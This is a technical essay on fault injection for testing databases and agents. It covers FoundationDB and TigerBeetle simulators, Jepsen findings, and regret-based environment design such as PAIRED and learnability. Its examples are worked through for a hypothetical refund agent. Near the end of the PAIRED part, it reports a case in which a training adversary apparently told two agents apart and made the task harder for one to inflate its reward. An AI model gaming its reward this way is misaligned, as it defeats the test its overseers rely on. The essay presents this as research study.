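Before carrying out a requested kill, the simulator sorts the cluster's processes into two lists. The "dead" list contains those that are already down or out of service, plus those the kill would remove. The "left" list contains the rest. The function canKillProcesses then checks whether the cluster could survive without the "dead" processes. If it could, the kill goes ahead. Otherwise, the simulator can substitute a milder fault, such as an ordinary reboot, after which the machine comes back with its data.

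A separate policy object defines the survival rule, and a tester can replace it. Without a policy, the simulator allows every kill. Suppose the policy requires at least one usable copy of every record to remain, and machines 1, 2 and 3 hold the three copies of one record. The test kills machine 1 and then machine 2. When it tries to kill machine 3, the dead list contains all three, so the simulator reboots machine 3 instead. A fixed limit of two crashes would have given the same protection here, but it would also allow only two crashes in a cluster of a hundred machines that could survive losing dozens.

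This check makes even a request to kill every machine reasonable. The simulator's killAll function goes through the machines one at a time and repeats the check before each kill. It kills the first machines, but once another loss would make the cluster unrecoverable, the policy can turn the remaining kills into reboots.

The simulator permanently protects some processes by turning every request to kill them into a reboot. For example, it protects one of its simulated web servers, so that server will come back even if a test kills all the others.

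The refund agent needs both kinds of rule: permanent protection for R, and the check for L and S. Either lookup tool may fail permanently, but the simulator must then protect the other.

The check doesn't cover the network, where slow or broken connections have a time limit in seconds instead. The simulator also has a switch, speedUpSimulation, that immediately clears these network faults, stops injecting disk errors and rejects any kill that the test doesn't explicitly force. This gives the database a quiet period, like the rounds after EFF in Molly.

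### Which copies may be corrupted

A machine can also keep running while part of its disk is damaged. TigerBeetle's replicas, the machines that each hold a copy of the database, store identical bytes in identical places. A replica can therefore replace a damaged block with the same block from any replica where it is intact, and one intact copy is enough to repair all the others.

The VOPR uses what its developers call a fault atlas to decide where corruption may occur. According to *disk fault model*, a set of design notes for another simulator, the atlas chooses which replicas and storage regions are eligible for faults, so that the simulator doesn't create situations that no database could recover from. FoundationDB checks each kill when a test requests it, whereas an atlas marks where faults are acceptable.

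Take one block with copies on replicas A, B and C, and suppose the only requirement is that one intact copy survives:

| Damaged copies | Intact copies | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | yes | there is nothing to repair |
| A, B or C alone | 2 | yes | either of the others can supply the block |
| A and B, A and C, or B and C | 1 | yes | the last copy can repair the other two |
| A, B and C | 0 | no | no replica can supply the block |

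This rule allows seven of the eight patterns. A stricter rule that required a majority of copies to stay intact would allow only four, and the simulator would never test whether the database can recover from its last intact copy.

The difference from a fixed limit on damaged copies grows quickly with the number of blocks. TigerBeetle gives the example of a cluster in which every replica is missing six out of nine blocks, but each block still exists somewhere. With three replicas, 18 of the 27 copies are gone and the cluster can still recover. But damage to all three copies of one block is fatal, so a fixed limit that guarantees recovery can allow at most two damaged copies. That limit permits 379 patterns of damage, while requiring at least one intact copy of each block permits 7⁹, or about 40 million.

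An intact copy is only useful if the other replicas can reach it. If A and B have damaged copies of a block and C then crashes permanently, A and B can't recover the block even though C's disk is fine. The simulator has to check crash and corruption limits together, because limits that each look safe separately can still combine to make recovery impossible.

For some data, one intact copy isn't enough for recovery. *TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (Kingsbury, 2025) reports Jepsen tests that damaged every replica's file, but in different places on each. The database recovered from damage to most parts of the file, except the write-ahead log, which holds recent operations. If the newest entry in a replica's log is damaged, the replica can't rely on its own file and needs help from the other replicas to recover. Some replicas lag behind others, so their newest entries can be in different places, and damage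 in a different place on each replica can still hit the newest entry on most of them. In the tests, this often left the whole cluster unusable. Whoever writes the rule for acceptable corruption has to know how the recovery protocol works, because a rule that only counted intact copies would have allowed these faults.

The VOPR also accounts for the faults when it checks the result of a run. If a replica is still missing a block at the end, the simulator searches the other replicas for an intact copy. If it finds one, the database failed to make a repair it could have made. If no replica has an intact copy, this check does not count the missing block as a failure.

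A similar check applies to replicas that restart. With one technical exception, a replica may wait for help from the others only if the simulator actually damaged its log. Otherwise, if all the replicas restarted at once, they could all wait for one another. An agent test could judge escalation similarly, by comparing the injector's fault record with a list of the routes.

### Healing the core and freezing the rest

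Until 2023, the VOPR might randomly crash a healthy replica or restart a dead one at every step, and any break in the network eventually healed. TigerBeetle's *Simulation Testing For Liveness* (2023) explains that this was a good way to look for safety violations but could hide a stuck cluster.

Suppose replica A can send messages to B and C but can't receive any. A receives nothing from the primary, the replica that puts requests in order, so it calls for a change of primary, and B and C agree. A doesn't receive anything from the new primary either, so it calls for another change, and the cluster never resumes processing transactions. TigerBeetle once had this bug. Its developers found it by reading the code, not through simulation, because the simulator would eventually have restored the connection to A and the cluster would have recovered before anyone noticed a problem.

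The developers responded by adding a liveness mode. A run begins with the usual random faults. The simulator then chooses a core, which is a group of replicas large enough to keep the database running. It restarts any core replicas that are down, repairs the connections within the core, and makes every fault outside it permanent. The core then has to process all the transactions within a time limit, without help from the other replicas. TigerBeetle's *Cluster Recommendations* advise a cluster of six replicas. Electing a new primary in a cluster of that size takes four replicas, so a core that might need to elect one must have at least four members.

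Liveness mode makes faults outside a sufficient group of replicas permanent, then tests whether that group can work while the other replicas stay broken or even keep sending it unhelpful messages. This is a much stronger requirement than a quiet period for the whole cluster, which would only test whether the database recovers once its surroundings do.

It soon found a new bug. Replica A was missing log entries 5 and 6. B had only entry 6 and C had only entry 5, so together they had everything A needed. A alternated its requests between B and C to spread the load, but it also alternated between the two entries, so it always requested entry 5 from B and entry 6 from C. A restart would have reset the counter and broken the pattern, which is why the older mode could miss the bug. Without a restart, A kept sending requests to the wrong replicas until the simulator reported a failure.

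A fault search should find failures like this one, because the missing entries were available and a small change to A's behaviour would have recovered them. An equivalent test for the refund agent would keep S and R working and leave L broken for the whole episode, so an agent that only succeeds by waiting for L to come back would fail.

Tests written with Jepsen commonly stop injecting faults and heal the network before the final reads. If a client can't find a record while the network is broken, the record may be lost or merely unreachable, and healing the network helps to distinguish the two cases. In the final phase of Kingsbury's TigerBeetle tests, clients kept querying the writes they had not yet seen until the database gave a definite answer about whether each one existed. These reads make the safety check more reliable, but they can't replace a test like liveness mode, because a database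 that was stuck until the network healed could still answer them all correctly.

### What the checks hide

The most obvious gap is the case where recovery is impossible. According to TigerBeetle's documentation, as quoted by Kingsbury, the system will halt safely if a record is corrupted on every replica. A simulator that always leaves one copy intact can't test this. For the agent, the equivalent of halting safely is to escalate, and an agent that has encountered only solvable episodes has never needed to do so.

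A test in FoundationDB's simulator can skip the survival check by forcing a kill, although protected processes still only reboot. This is useful if the tester also changes what counts as success. Otherwise, the adversary can win by destroying the last copy of a record, because the test then fails the database for not returning data it had no way to recover.

A check can also be too strict without anyone noticing. If it turned 90% of kills into reboots, a night of testing would look far more severe than it was. FoundationDB's simulator logs both the requested kill and the one it carried out, which makes this easy to measure. Anyone who builds a similar check for agents should log both too, and review the refused faults from time to time.

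The same mistake can also appear in both the check and the database. Developers who overlook a way for data to survive may never write the code to recover it, and may also stop the simulator from creating that situation. Testing by an outsider helps catch such mistakes.

### What Jepsen found in TigerBeetle

TigerBeetle paid for such a test. Kingsbury tested versions 0.16.11 to 0.16.30 and found seven crashes and two safety problems. One safety problem was minor because it affected only timestamps in a debugging feature the developers had added for the tests. The other was serious because queries that filtered on more than one field often left out some or all of the matching records.

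This happened frequently in clusters with no faults. TigerBeetle had about twenty fuzzers, programs that test software with random inputs. Four of them ran queries, and all four missed the bug. TigerBeetle's *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) traces the miss to the workload, the set of operations that the tests performed.

Suppose a user searches for transfers with ledger number 3 and code 289. One index lists the transfers with that ledger number, at times 2, 5 and 9. Another lists those with that code, at times 5, 7 and 9. To find the transfers on both lists, the database compares the first entries, 2 and 5, and skips ahead in the first list to 5. The bug was in this skipping step and could make the database stop too early and drop the remaining results.

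Two of the four fuzzers never combined indexes. The other two, including the VOPR, did, but the VOPR chose its queries in advance and made every transfer match exactly one of them. The first query looked for code 1 together with the values 1,000 and 1,000,000 in two other fields, the second for code 2 with 2,000 and 2,000,000, and so on. A transfer that matched one of a query's conditions therefore matched the others too. The lists were always identical, so the database never had to skip. (The remaining fuzzer used similar logic.)

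The developers had a sensible reason for this design, which let them check a query by counting its results instead of writing a second, simplified version of the whole query system to compare against. Kingsbury wrote such a version in over 1,600 lines of code, so he could check the exact answers to much less orderly queries. No change to the fault budget or the atlas would have exposed the bug, because the developers' test inputs were too orderly.

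The VOPR missed a different bug because of its failure model. Blocks on TigerBeetle's disks can end in unused padding, which should contain only zeros. The checksum that detects corruption doesn't cover this padding, but a separate check crashed the database if the padding contained anything else. When Kingsbury flipped single bits on the disk, a flip in the padding could stop a replica from starting. The VOPR corrupted whole sectors, which made the checksum fail, so the database repaired the sector before it reached the padding check. The VOPR would have found the bug by injecting milder faults, but not by injecting more of the same severe ones.

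| Finding | What triggered it | Why the simulator missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing query results | an ordinary query | the workload was too orderly |
| Crash on corrupted padding | one flipped bit, then a restart | the failure model corrupted only whole sectors |
| Three kinds of crash during upgrades | upgrading the software | there were no randomized tests of upgrades between versions |
| Very slow responses | one crashed or paused machine | the simulations did not yet measure speed under faults |

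None of these needed a fault that would have made the cluster unrecoverable, so the rule that protects the last copy isn't why they were missed.

A liveness check could have passed the slow responses, because liveness requires only that requests eventually finish, and these did. In one test of three machines, killing one raised the time per request from at most 50 milliseconds to roughly 100 seconds until the machine came back almost 1,000 seconds later. The replicas passed new data around a ring, and the dead machine interrupted it. An agent with a limited number of calls, or a customer waiting for a refund, would have given up long before the requests finished.

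### How the developers responded

TigerBeetle's developers fixed the query bug in version 0.16.17. They also rewrote the fuzzer to create random records, run random queries and compare the exact results with a detailed model. They report that the new version reproduces the bug easily. For the padding crashes, they added single-byte errors to the VOPR and changed the database to repair damaged padding instead of crashing.

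By version 0.16.43 the TigerBeetle team had also added performance tests to the simulator and made the ring adjust itself to slow or failed machines, and they planned more tests of upgrades. TigerBeetle's *A Tale Of Four Fuzzers* (2025) describes an overhaul of the database's routing for which the team wrote four new fuzzers. As of version 0.16.45, the client software still retried failed requests forever, even when it could determine that a request had never reached the server. Kingsbury recommended returning an error in such cases so that the application can handle it.

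TigerBeetle concludes that a fuzzer may stop finding bugs simply because it has exhausted the part of the system it can reach, and recommends running simpler, broader, less efficient tests alongside the targeted ones. For the refund agent, this means varying the requests as well as the faults. If every test customer has only one order, for example, no choice of faults on L, S and R will show whether the agent refunds the right order when a customer has two.

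## PAIRED: a second agent as evidence that a task can be solved

The FoundationDB and TigerBeetle simulators can hold back fatal faults because their developers know what a cluster needs to recover. For many environments, nobody can write a rule for what makes a task solvable. PAIRED, a training method that Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses a second agent instead. If that agent completes a task, the task is solvable, even if nobody has listed the routes to the goal.

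### Three ways to design an environment

Dennis and colleagues call the underlying problem unsupervised environment design. A developer leaves some features of an environment open, such as the positions of a maze's walls, and a program called the designer sets them. These features are the environment's free parameters, and θ stands for one setting of all of them. The parameters can also vary within an episode, as a force pushing on a robot might, so θ can be a schedule of faults.

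Formally, a designer is a function that takes the agent's policy π (its rule for choosing actions) and returns a probability distribution over settings. Let U(π, θ) be the total reward that π can expect in setting θ. Then

Regret(π, θ) = U(best policy for θ, θ) − U(π, θ).

Each way of designing environments corresponds to a classical rule for choosing a policy when nobody knows which setting will come up:

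| Designer | Setting it picks for the current π | Policy that the rule prefers | Name of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any θ, with equal probability | highest average of U(π, θ) | insufficient reason (Laplace) |
| Minimax | the θ with the lowest U(π, θ) | highest value of min over θ of U(π, θ) | maximin (Wald) |
| Regret | the θ with the highest Regret(π, θ) | lowest value of max over θ of Regret(π, θ) | minimax regret (Savage) |

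Dennis and colleagues use small payoff tables to show how the first two rules go wrong, and one of the tables fits the refund agent well. Suppose one policy escalates immediately and always scores 0, while another tries to pay the refund, which scores 100 if the payment tool R works and −1 if R is down, because of the wasted calls. The maximin rule compares the worst cases, 0 and −1, and selects the policy that never tries. A single unwinnable setting is enough to cause this. The regret rule compares the most that each policy could lose through its choice. Escalating immediately can lose 100 points and trying can lose 1, so the regret rule selects trying.

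Random design has a different weakness, which is that it can favor a policy that sometimes fails. The second example has five settings. One policy scores 75 in all of them, which counts as success, and five others each score 100 in four settings and 0 in the fifth. The steady policy averages 75 and the others average 80, so the rule of insufficient reason picks one of the others. The regret rule picks the steady policy because its maximum regret is 25, against 100 for the others.

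### How PAIRED works

To calculate regret exactly, the designer would have to know the best possible score in every setting, which is rarely available. PAIRED estimates it with two agents. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to train, and the antagonist is a second agent on the designer's side. All three start out untrained and repeat these steps:

1. The designer chooses a setting, for example by placing the start, the goal and the walls of a maze.
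2. The protagonist plays several episodes in it.
3. The antagonist plays several episodes in the same maze.
4. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
5. Reinforcement learning updates all three. The designer and the antagonist receive the estimated regret as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

The designer's reward was regret in every experiment, but in some the two agents trained on the ordinary maze score instead, which led to more complex behaviour. Dennis and colleagues suspect that regret is a noisy reward for an agent because it depends partly on how well the other agent happened to play.

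The maze score is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. With 250 steps allowed, some typical mazes would give the designer these rewards:

| Maze | Antagonist's score | Protagonist's score | Minimax designer's reward | Regret designer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 steps, both solve it | 0.96 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0 |
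| 25 steps, only the antagonist solves it | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 100 steps, only the antagonist solves it | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |

A minimax designer gets its highest possible reward, 0, from any maze the protagonist fails, whether or not the maze can be solved. Walling off the goal is its safest choice, because the protagonist may later learn to solve a solvable maze.

The regret designer gets no reward for a walled-off goal. It gets more reward for the 25-step maze than for the 100-step one, because the antagonist scores higher for finishing sooner. In *PAIRED* (2021), Jaques and Dennis explain that regret therefore favours the easiest task that the protagonist still fails. When the protagonist learns to solve that task, the designer has to move to a slightly harder one, which produces a curriculum that nobody had to plan.

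Using the antagonist's best score makes sense because a single success shows that a maze is solvable. But luck can also raise the best score. Suppose both agents solve a task half the time, each plays four episodes, and a success scores 1. The antagonist will succeed at least once in 94% of such batches, while the protagonist averages 0.5, so the estimated regret averages about 0.44 even though neither agent is better. The estimate is zero for tasks that both agents always solve or never solve. So is learnability, p(1−p), where p is the success rate, which some later methods use instead.

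### The success theorem

Dennis and colleagues prove that, under three assumptions, a policy that minimizes its maximum regret succeeds in every setting where success is possible:

- Every outcome is either a success or a failure, and every success scores higher than every failure.
- The gap between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of scores within either class.
- Some single policy succeeds in every setting where any policy can.

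For the proof, let C be the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The policy in the third assumption and the best policy both succeed in any solvable setting and both fail in any unsolvable one. Their scores therefore always differ by less than C, so the first policy's regret is below C in every setting. A policy that fails in a solvable setting has a regret of at least C there, so it can't have the smallest maximum regret.

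Unsolvable settings don't invalidate this argument, because an agent's regret in them can't exceed the spread of failure scores. A tester who relies on the theorem therefore doesn't have to filter those settings out first.

But the maze scores violate the second assumption. Failures score 0 and successes score from 0.1 to almost 1, so the gap between failure and the lowest success is 0.1, while the spread among successes is about 0.9. An agent loses little more than 0.1 by giving up on a very long maze, but it can lose much more by wandering too long in a short one. The theorem therefore does not cover the paper's main experiment. A smaller bonus for speed would fix this. If successes scored between 0.8 and 1, the gap would be 0.8 and the spread 0.2.

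The third assumption fails when two settings require different actions and the agent can't tell them apart, as with the refund agent's two conflicting records. Beukman and colleagues use two T-shaped mazes, one with the goal at the left end and the other with the goal at the right. The agent can't see which maze it is in. The correct end scores 1 and the wrong end scores −1, so an agent that guesses averages 0 and has a regret of 1. Ordinary mazes in the same example have a regret of at most 0.9, so at equilibrium the designer presents each T-maze half the time and may never present an ordinary maze.

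The remedy, ReMiDi, runs the regret game in stages. After the first stage, it fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the environments the designer chose. It then removes those environments from the designer's options and repeats the game with the rest. In the paper's experiments with a lot of unavoidable regret, ReMiDi significantly outperformed the standard methods.

### A guarantee that holds only at equilibrium

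The success theorem describes a policy that minimizes its maximum regret, but PAIRED still has to find one. A second theorem shows that it has found one if none of the three players can gain by changing its strategy alone (a Nash equilibrium) and the designer and antagonist can't gain by changing theirs together.

It is essential that the designer and antagonist change together. Suppose the designer builds only impossible mazes and neither agent can solve any maze. This is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by learning to navigate when the goal is always walled off, and the designer gains nothing by opening a path when the antagonist would fail anyway. The designer and antagonist could escape only if the designer opened a path while the antagonist learned to follow it.

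Without assuming coordination, Dennis and colleagues prove the weaker result that, at any Nash equilibrium, the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every setting. This is useful if the antagonist is good, but if the antagonist can't solve anything, a protagonist that also solves nothing satisfies the condition.

Training may also never reach an equilibrium, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge, because each player is learning to respond to two others that keep changing. The evidence for PAIRED is therefore largely experimental.

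### What the designers built

The main experiments used a grid with 169 free squares. The designer placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls, and the agents saw only a small area in front of them. Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with random design, with a minimax designer (the same program without the antagonist), and with populations of minimax designers and agents. They trained each method five times.

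The PAIRED experiments measured progress by the length of the shortest path through the mazes that an agent had solved. Under PAIRED, the mazes began with short paths and few walls and gradually became more complex. The solved path length reached about 15 steps. Agents trained with minimax designers did about as well as those trained on random mazes, and populations did not help.

More recent work confirms that a designer with the wrong reward readily builds impossible tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), an adversary looked for levels with a low expected score in a game about finding cheese. In most training set-ups, about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable, compared with around 18% in the baseline distribution.

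Dennis and colleagues then tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed, with ten attempts for each of the five training runs. The two hardest gave these results:

| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random design | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED clearly did best, although 18% is only nine successes in 50 attempts. On the easy test mazes, which mostly needed nearly straight paths, all the methods did reasonably well.

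In a second experiment, the designer applied extra forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The limit on these forces rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own maximum strength over the first 300 rounds of training. Once the limit reached 100%, the minimax designer drove the robot's score to zero and kept it there, while the PAIRED designer left the task feasible. The robot trained with PAIRED also coped better when testers later changed its mass and friction. The lower limit had worked like a fault budget for the minimax designer, and training collapsed without it.

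PAIRED failed when the designer built mazes by going through all 169 squares and choosing what to put in each. The solved path length fell from about 15 to about 2. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained designer using this method mostly produced impossible mazes, so both agents failed, regret was zero, and the designer received no signal about how to improve. This is close to the useless equilibrium described above.

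They therefore recommend checking before training that random settings are often feasible. If the refund agent's designer started by permanently breaking each of the three tools with a probability of 50%, only 37.5% of episodes would be solvable, compared with 89% at a probability of 10%.

### When the antagonist is too weak

If the antagonist solves a task, the task is solvable, but its failure is only weak evidence that the task is impossible. If neither agent can solve a hard but solvable maze, both score 0 and the designer gets no reward, just as if the goal were walled off. PAIRED therefore protects the protagonist from impossible tasks, but it also discards solvable tasks that the antagonist can't do.

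An antagonist can also fail a solvable task by chance. If it solves the task in 5% of its attempts and gets four attempts, it will fail all four 81% of the time. More attempts make this less likely but take more compute.

The antagonist is also unlikely to be much ahead of the protagonist, because both train on the same tasks. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, tested this with mazes that could contain a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the agent could ignore both, but in a few the door blocked the only route to the goal. At first neither agent had learned to use the key, so both failed these mazes and the designer got little reward for building them. The protagonist therefore rarely practised with the key, and it did extremely poorly on test mazes that required one.

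Mead and colleagues found that PAIRED did about as well as random design on ordinary mazes, which is much worse for PAIRED than the original result.

*Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) describes the same limit in general terms. If the antagonist stops improving, the designer can no longer train the protagonist beyond the antagonist's level. An obvious fix is to let more agents play the antagonist. Dennis and colleagues tried a population of agents, with regret defined as the best score minus the average, and a version that needed less compute, with two agents, where the better one counted as the antagonist. Both beat random and minimax design on the hard test mazes but did worse than the original PAIRED, probably because the designer can't coordinate with an antagonist that keeps changing.

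The flexible antagonist did better in the web-navigation study. The designer built websites, and an improved version of PAIRED trained agents to fill in forms and follow links. Jaques and Dennis report a 75% success rate on standard web tasks, four times that of the strongest competing curriculum method.

### Repairs to the training

Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, looked at two other failures.

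The first was that the designer settled on a narrow range of environments. It receives a reward only after finishing a whole maze, so it has trouble learning which of its many decisions affected the reward. In one set of experiments, its mazes became emptier as training went on.

In a car-racing game, the designer exploited the protagonist's weaknesses early on, and the protagonist fell behind and never recovered. After five million steps of training, it still couldn't drive around simple round tracks that were easy for the antagonist. These easy tracks kept producing regret, so the designer had no incentive to build harder ones. The protagonist learned almost nothing even though every task was solvable, so evidence that another agent can do a task doesn't guarantee that the protagonist can learn it from its own attempts.

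Mediratta and colleagues tried three fixes. They added an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping choices varied, to the designer and both agents. They used behavioural cloning to train the protagonist to imitate the antagonist and, in some versions, also to train the antagonist to imitate the protagonist. Finally, they replaced the learned designer with a search that randomly modified existing environments.

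The next table gives the results of the first two. The maze figures are average solve rates over 12 test mazes, and the racing figures are average scores over 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The competing methods, Robust PLR and ACCEL, select or modify random environments and estimate regret without an antagonist.

| Training environment | Original PAIRED | With entropy bonus | With one-way cloning only | Best combination | Competing method |
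|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes with 25 walls | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.59 (bonus and one-way cloning) | 0.64 (Robust PLR) |
| Mazes with 0 to 60 walls | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.52 (bonus alone) | 0.61 (ACCEL) |
| Car racing | 26 | 498 | 129 | 641 (bonus and two-way cloning) | 531 (Robust PLR) |

The entropy bonus was the most reliable fix. Cloning was less predictable. On its own it made the agents worse in the 25-wall mazes, and adding it to the bonus did not help in the mazes with up to 60 walls. Replacing the designer with a search helped less than the bonus in the mazes. In a two-legged walking task, this version beat the original PAIRED but not ACCEL.

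These gains are large, but the best combination differed each time, so someone using PAIRED in a new environment would not know which to choose. Three of the test mazes and three of the test tracks were also used to tune the methods, which probably inflates the results slightly.

None of these repairs gives the antagonist a skill that neither agent has. Cloning copies the antagonist's existing skills, so it would help a protagonist that has fallen behind but would not have helped with the key and the locked door. Someone testing language-model agents could also use a more capable model as the antagonist. This would make the antagonist's failures more informative, but the gap between the two agents could then last as long as it did in the racing game.

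### Both agents must face the same faults

The antagonist's success is evidence about the protagonist's task only if both agents had the same task. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training failed when the developers of PAIRED let the adversary change the resistance of a robot's joints during an episode. The adversary appeared to tell the two agents apart. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, which increased the difference in their scores.

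The developers never fully established how it recognized them. The agents may have begun to move differently, so that the robot's position showed which agent was in control. The antagonist might also have learned to return to positions that identified it.

In the hopping-robot experiment, the designer could not treat the two agents differently, because it saw only the time step and both agents received the same forces. A fault injector for tools needs a similar restriction. If it can read the agent's calls while choosing faults, it could break L for a protagonist that writes short queries and leave L working for an antagonist that writes long ones. The simplest protection is to fix the fault schedule before either agent starts and apply it to both, for example "the first three calls to L return an error", but the designer can then no longer time a fault to match what an agent is doing.

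### The refund agent under PAIRED

Suppose a completed refund scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The protagonist always calls L and then R, and it never tries S. With permanent faults, the designer's rewards are:

| Permanent fault on | Solvable? | Minimax reward | Regret reward if the antagonist finds S | Regret reward if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | yes | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| L | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
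| S | yes | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L and S | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A minimax designer gets the same reward for breaking L or R. A regret designer with a good antagonist gets a reward only for breaking L, the one fault here that exposes a mistake the protagonist could have avoided. This works without anyone specifying that R has no substitute. Once the protagonist learns to use S, no permanent fault earns the designer a reward, whereas Molly would still report R.

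If the antagonist never finds S, the designer can't tell a fault on L from a fault on R and has no reason to choose either. A tester who knows about S can avoid this by checking that the antagonist succeeds on a few tasks that require S. The antagonist's successful runs are also worth saving, because each one records a working route under a particular set of faults. Later methods for language models give the agent a hint instead of relying on a separate antagonist.

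Transient faults work the same way. If R fails twice and then recovers, the designer earns a reward when the antagonist retries and the protagonist gives up.

The conflicting records are harder to handle. If both agents guess which amount is right, the antagonist will probably guess correctly at least once in several attempts. PAIRED counts a lucky success the same as a skilled one, so the designer keeps earning regret from a task on which skill doesn't help. Counting the antagonist's successes only when it can repeat them would remove most of these cases.

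The designer gets no reward for breaking R only because every failure scores the same. Suppose that escalating scores 0.3, inventing a refund scores 0, and completing a refund scores between 0.8 and 1 depending on the number of calls. If R is down, an antagonist that escalates scores 0.3 more than a protagonist that invents a refund, so the designer gets a reward for an unwinnable episode. This is desirable, because the protagonist could have behaved better. These scores also meet the condition of the success theorem, since the gap of 0.5 between the worst success and the best failure exceeds the spread within each class. If escalating scored 0.6, the gap would shrink to 0.2 while failures ranged from 0 to 0.6, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that the agent pays the refund whenever it can.

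## Success rates and feasibility thresholds in place of regret

The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how well its antagonist performs, and the antagonist also has to play every environment. Other methods score a task from the agent's own attempts at it, using its predicted return, its best return so far, or its success rate.

### Estimating regret from the agent's own predictions

*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) builds on Prioritized Level Replay (PLR). A level is one setting of an environment, such as one maze. A generator produces levels at random, the agent tries them, and the program scores each one. The highest-scoring levels go into a buffer for the agent to replay later.

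In the improved version, Robust PLR, the agent learns only from replayed levels, and its first attempt at a random level is used only to score that level. This discards a lot of data, but learning from random levels can push the agent towards a policy that does better on typical levels and worse on the worst ones. Agents trained with Robust PLR did better on unfamiliar mazes and race tracks than those trained with PAIRED or the original PLR.

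In place of an antagonist, Jiang and colleagues use the agent's value function, V, which the agent learns during training and which predicts how much reward is still to come. They build two estimates of regret from it:

- Positive value loss measures how far the agent's results exceeded its predictions at each step, counts any shortfall as zero, and averages over the episode.
- Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest score the agent has ever achieved on the level, subtracts the prediction at each step, and averages the differences.

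Both depend heavily on how accurate V is. Suppose a refund scores 1 and anything else scores 0. The refund agent always succeeds when nothing is broken, succeeds half the time when lookup tool L is down, and never succeeds when payment tool R is down. For simplicity, assume V stays the same throughout an episode. An accurate V predicts 1, 0.5 and 0 in the three cases. A V that doesn't distinguish the cases predicts their average, 0.5, every time.

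| Tool down | True regret | Positive value loss, accurate V | Maximum Monte Carlo, accurate V | Positive value loss, V = 0.5 | Maximum Monte Carlo, V = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

With accurate predictions, both estimates are highest for the fault on L, the one worth practising. With the vague predictions, positive value loss is highest for the task the agent has already mastered, and maximum Monte Carlo doesn't distinguish that task from the fault on L. Neither estimate is highest for the fault on R in either case.

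### The scores follow success rate

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues found much the same problem in practice in *No Regrets* (2024). They took an agent that PLR had trained to steer a simulated robot and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate. Maximum Monte Carlo showed no correlation with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and a slight correlation with how often it already succeeded. Positive value loss did a little better, but was so noisy that it ranked solved levels alongside useful ones. They suspect the agent's value predictions cause this, because a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings can't judge how hard the rest of the map is.

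The effect on training was large. PLR and ACCEL, a related method that also makes random changes to high-scoring levels, both store levels in a buffer for practice. On average, the agents already succeeded in 84% to 97% of their attempts at the stored levels, so they mostly practiced things they could already do.

Rutherford and colleagues replaced the regret estimates with learnability, p(1−p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. The first factor is the chance that an attempt produces a success to learn from, and the second is how much the success rate can still rise. Learnability is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.0475 for one it solves 5% or 95% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves.

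In one configuration, Sampling for Learnability generates 5,000 random levels, runs the current agent on each several times, and keeps the levels with the highest learnability. The agent trains on these for 50 updates, sometimes with random levels mixed in, before the method makes a new selection. The selected levels had an average learnability of 0.22, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 in the PLR and ACCEL buffers.

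The robustness test measured each agent's success on the levels where it did worst, out of 10,000 randomly generated solvable levels. Sampling for Learnability beat the existing methods on this test in all four domains tried, but the methods were about equal when success was averaged over all levels of the single-robot task.

One of their comparisons shows why the filter for impossible tasks matters. When success scores 1, failure scores 0, and some policy always succeeds, regret is exactly 1−p. Training on levels with the highest 1−p worked about as well as learnability in the single-robot task, but only when the program excluded unsolvable levels first. Without that filter it did poorly, because 1−p is highest for levels that nobody can solve, so selecting for it is the same as using the minimax reward.

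Giving the same score to every level with a success rate strictly between 0% and 100% did worse than p(1−p) but still beat the earlier methods in both domains tested. A fault tester could therefore get much of the benefit from the crude rule of keeping faults that the agent survives only some of the time.

Learnability has since become more widely used. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026), for example, uses it to choose training levels and cites these findings as the reason. Its main drawback is that it requires extra attempts. In the maze experiments, these took only about two seconds of a 38-second training cycle because the simulator could run up to 25,000 mazes in parallel. The same procedure would take far more time and compute with a language-model agent that needs several minutes and a few dozen tool calls per attempt.

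### Scoring the moment a run goes wrong

Mead and colleagues tried to improve the regret estimate instead. They point out that positive value loss favors levels where the agent does better than expected, but on a hard level it will usually do worse. Maximum Monte Carlo only works if the agent gets at least one high score, which is also unlikely on a hard level.

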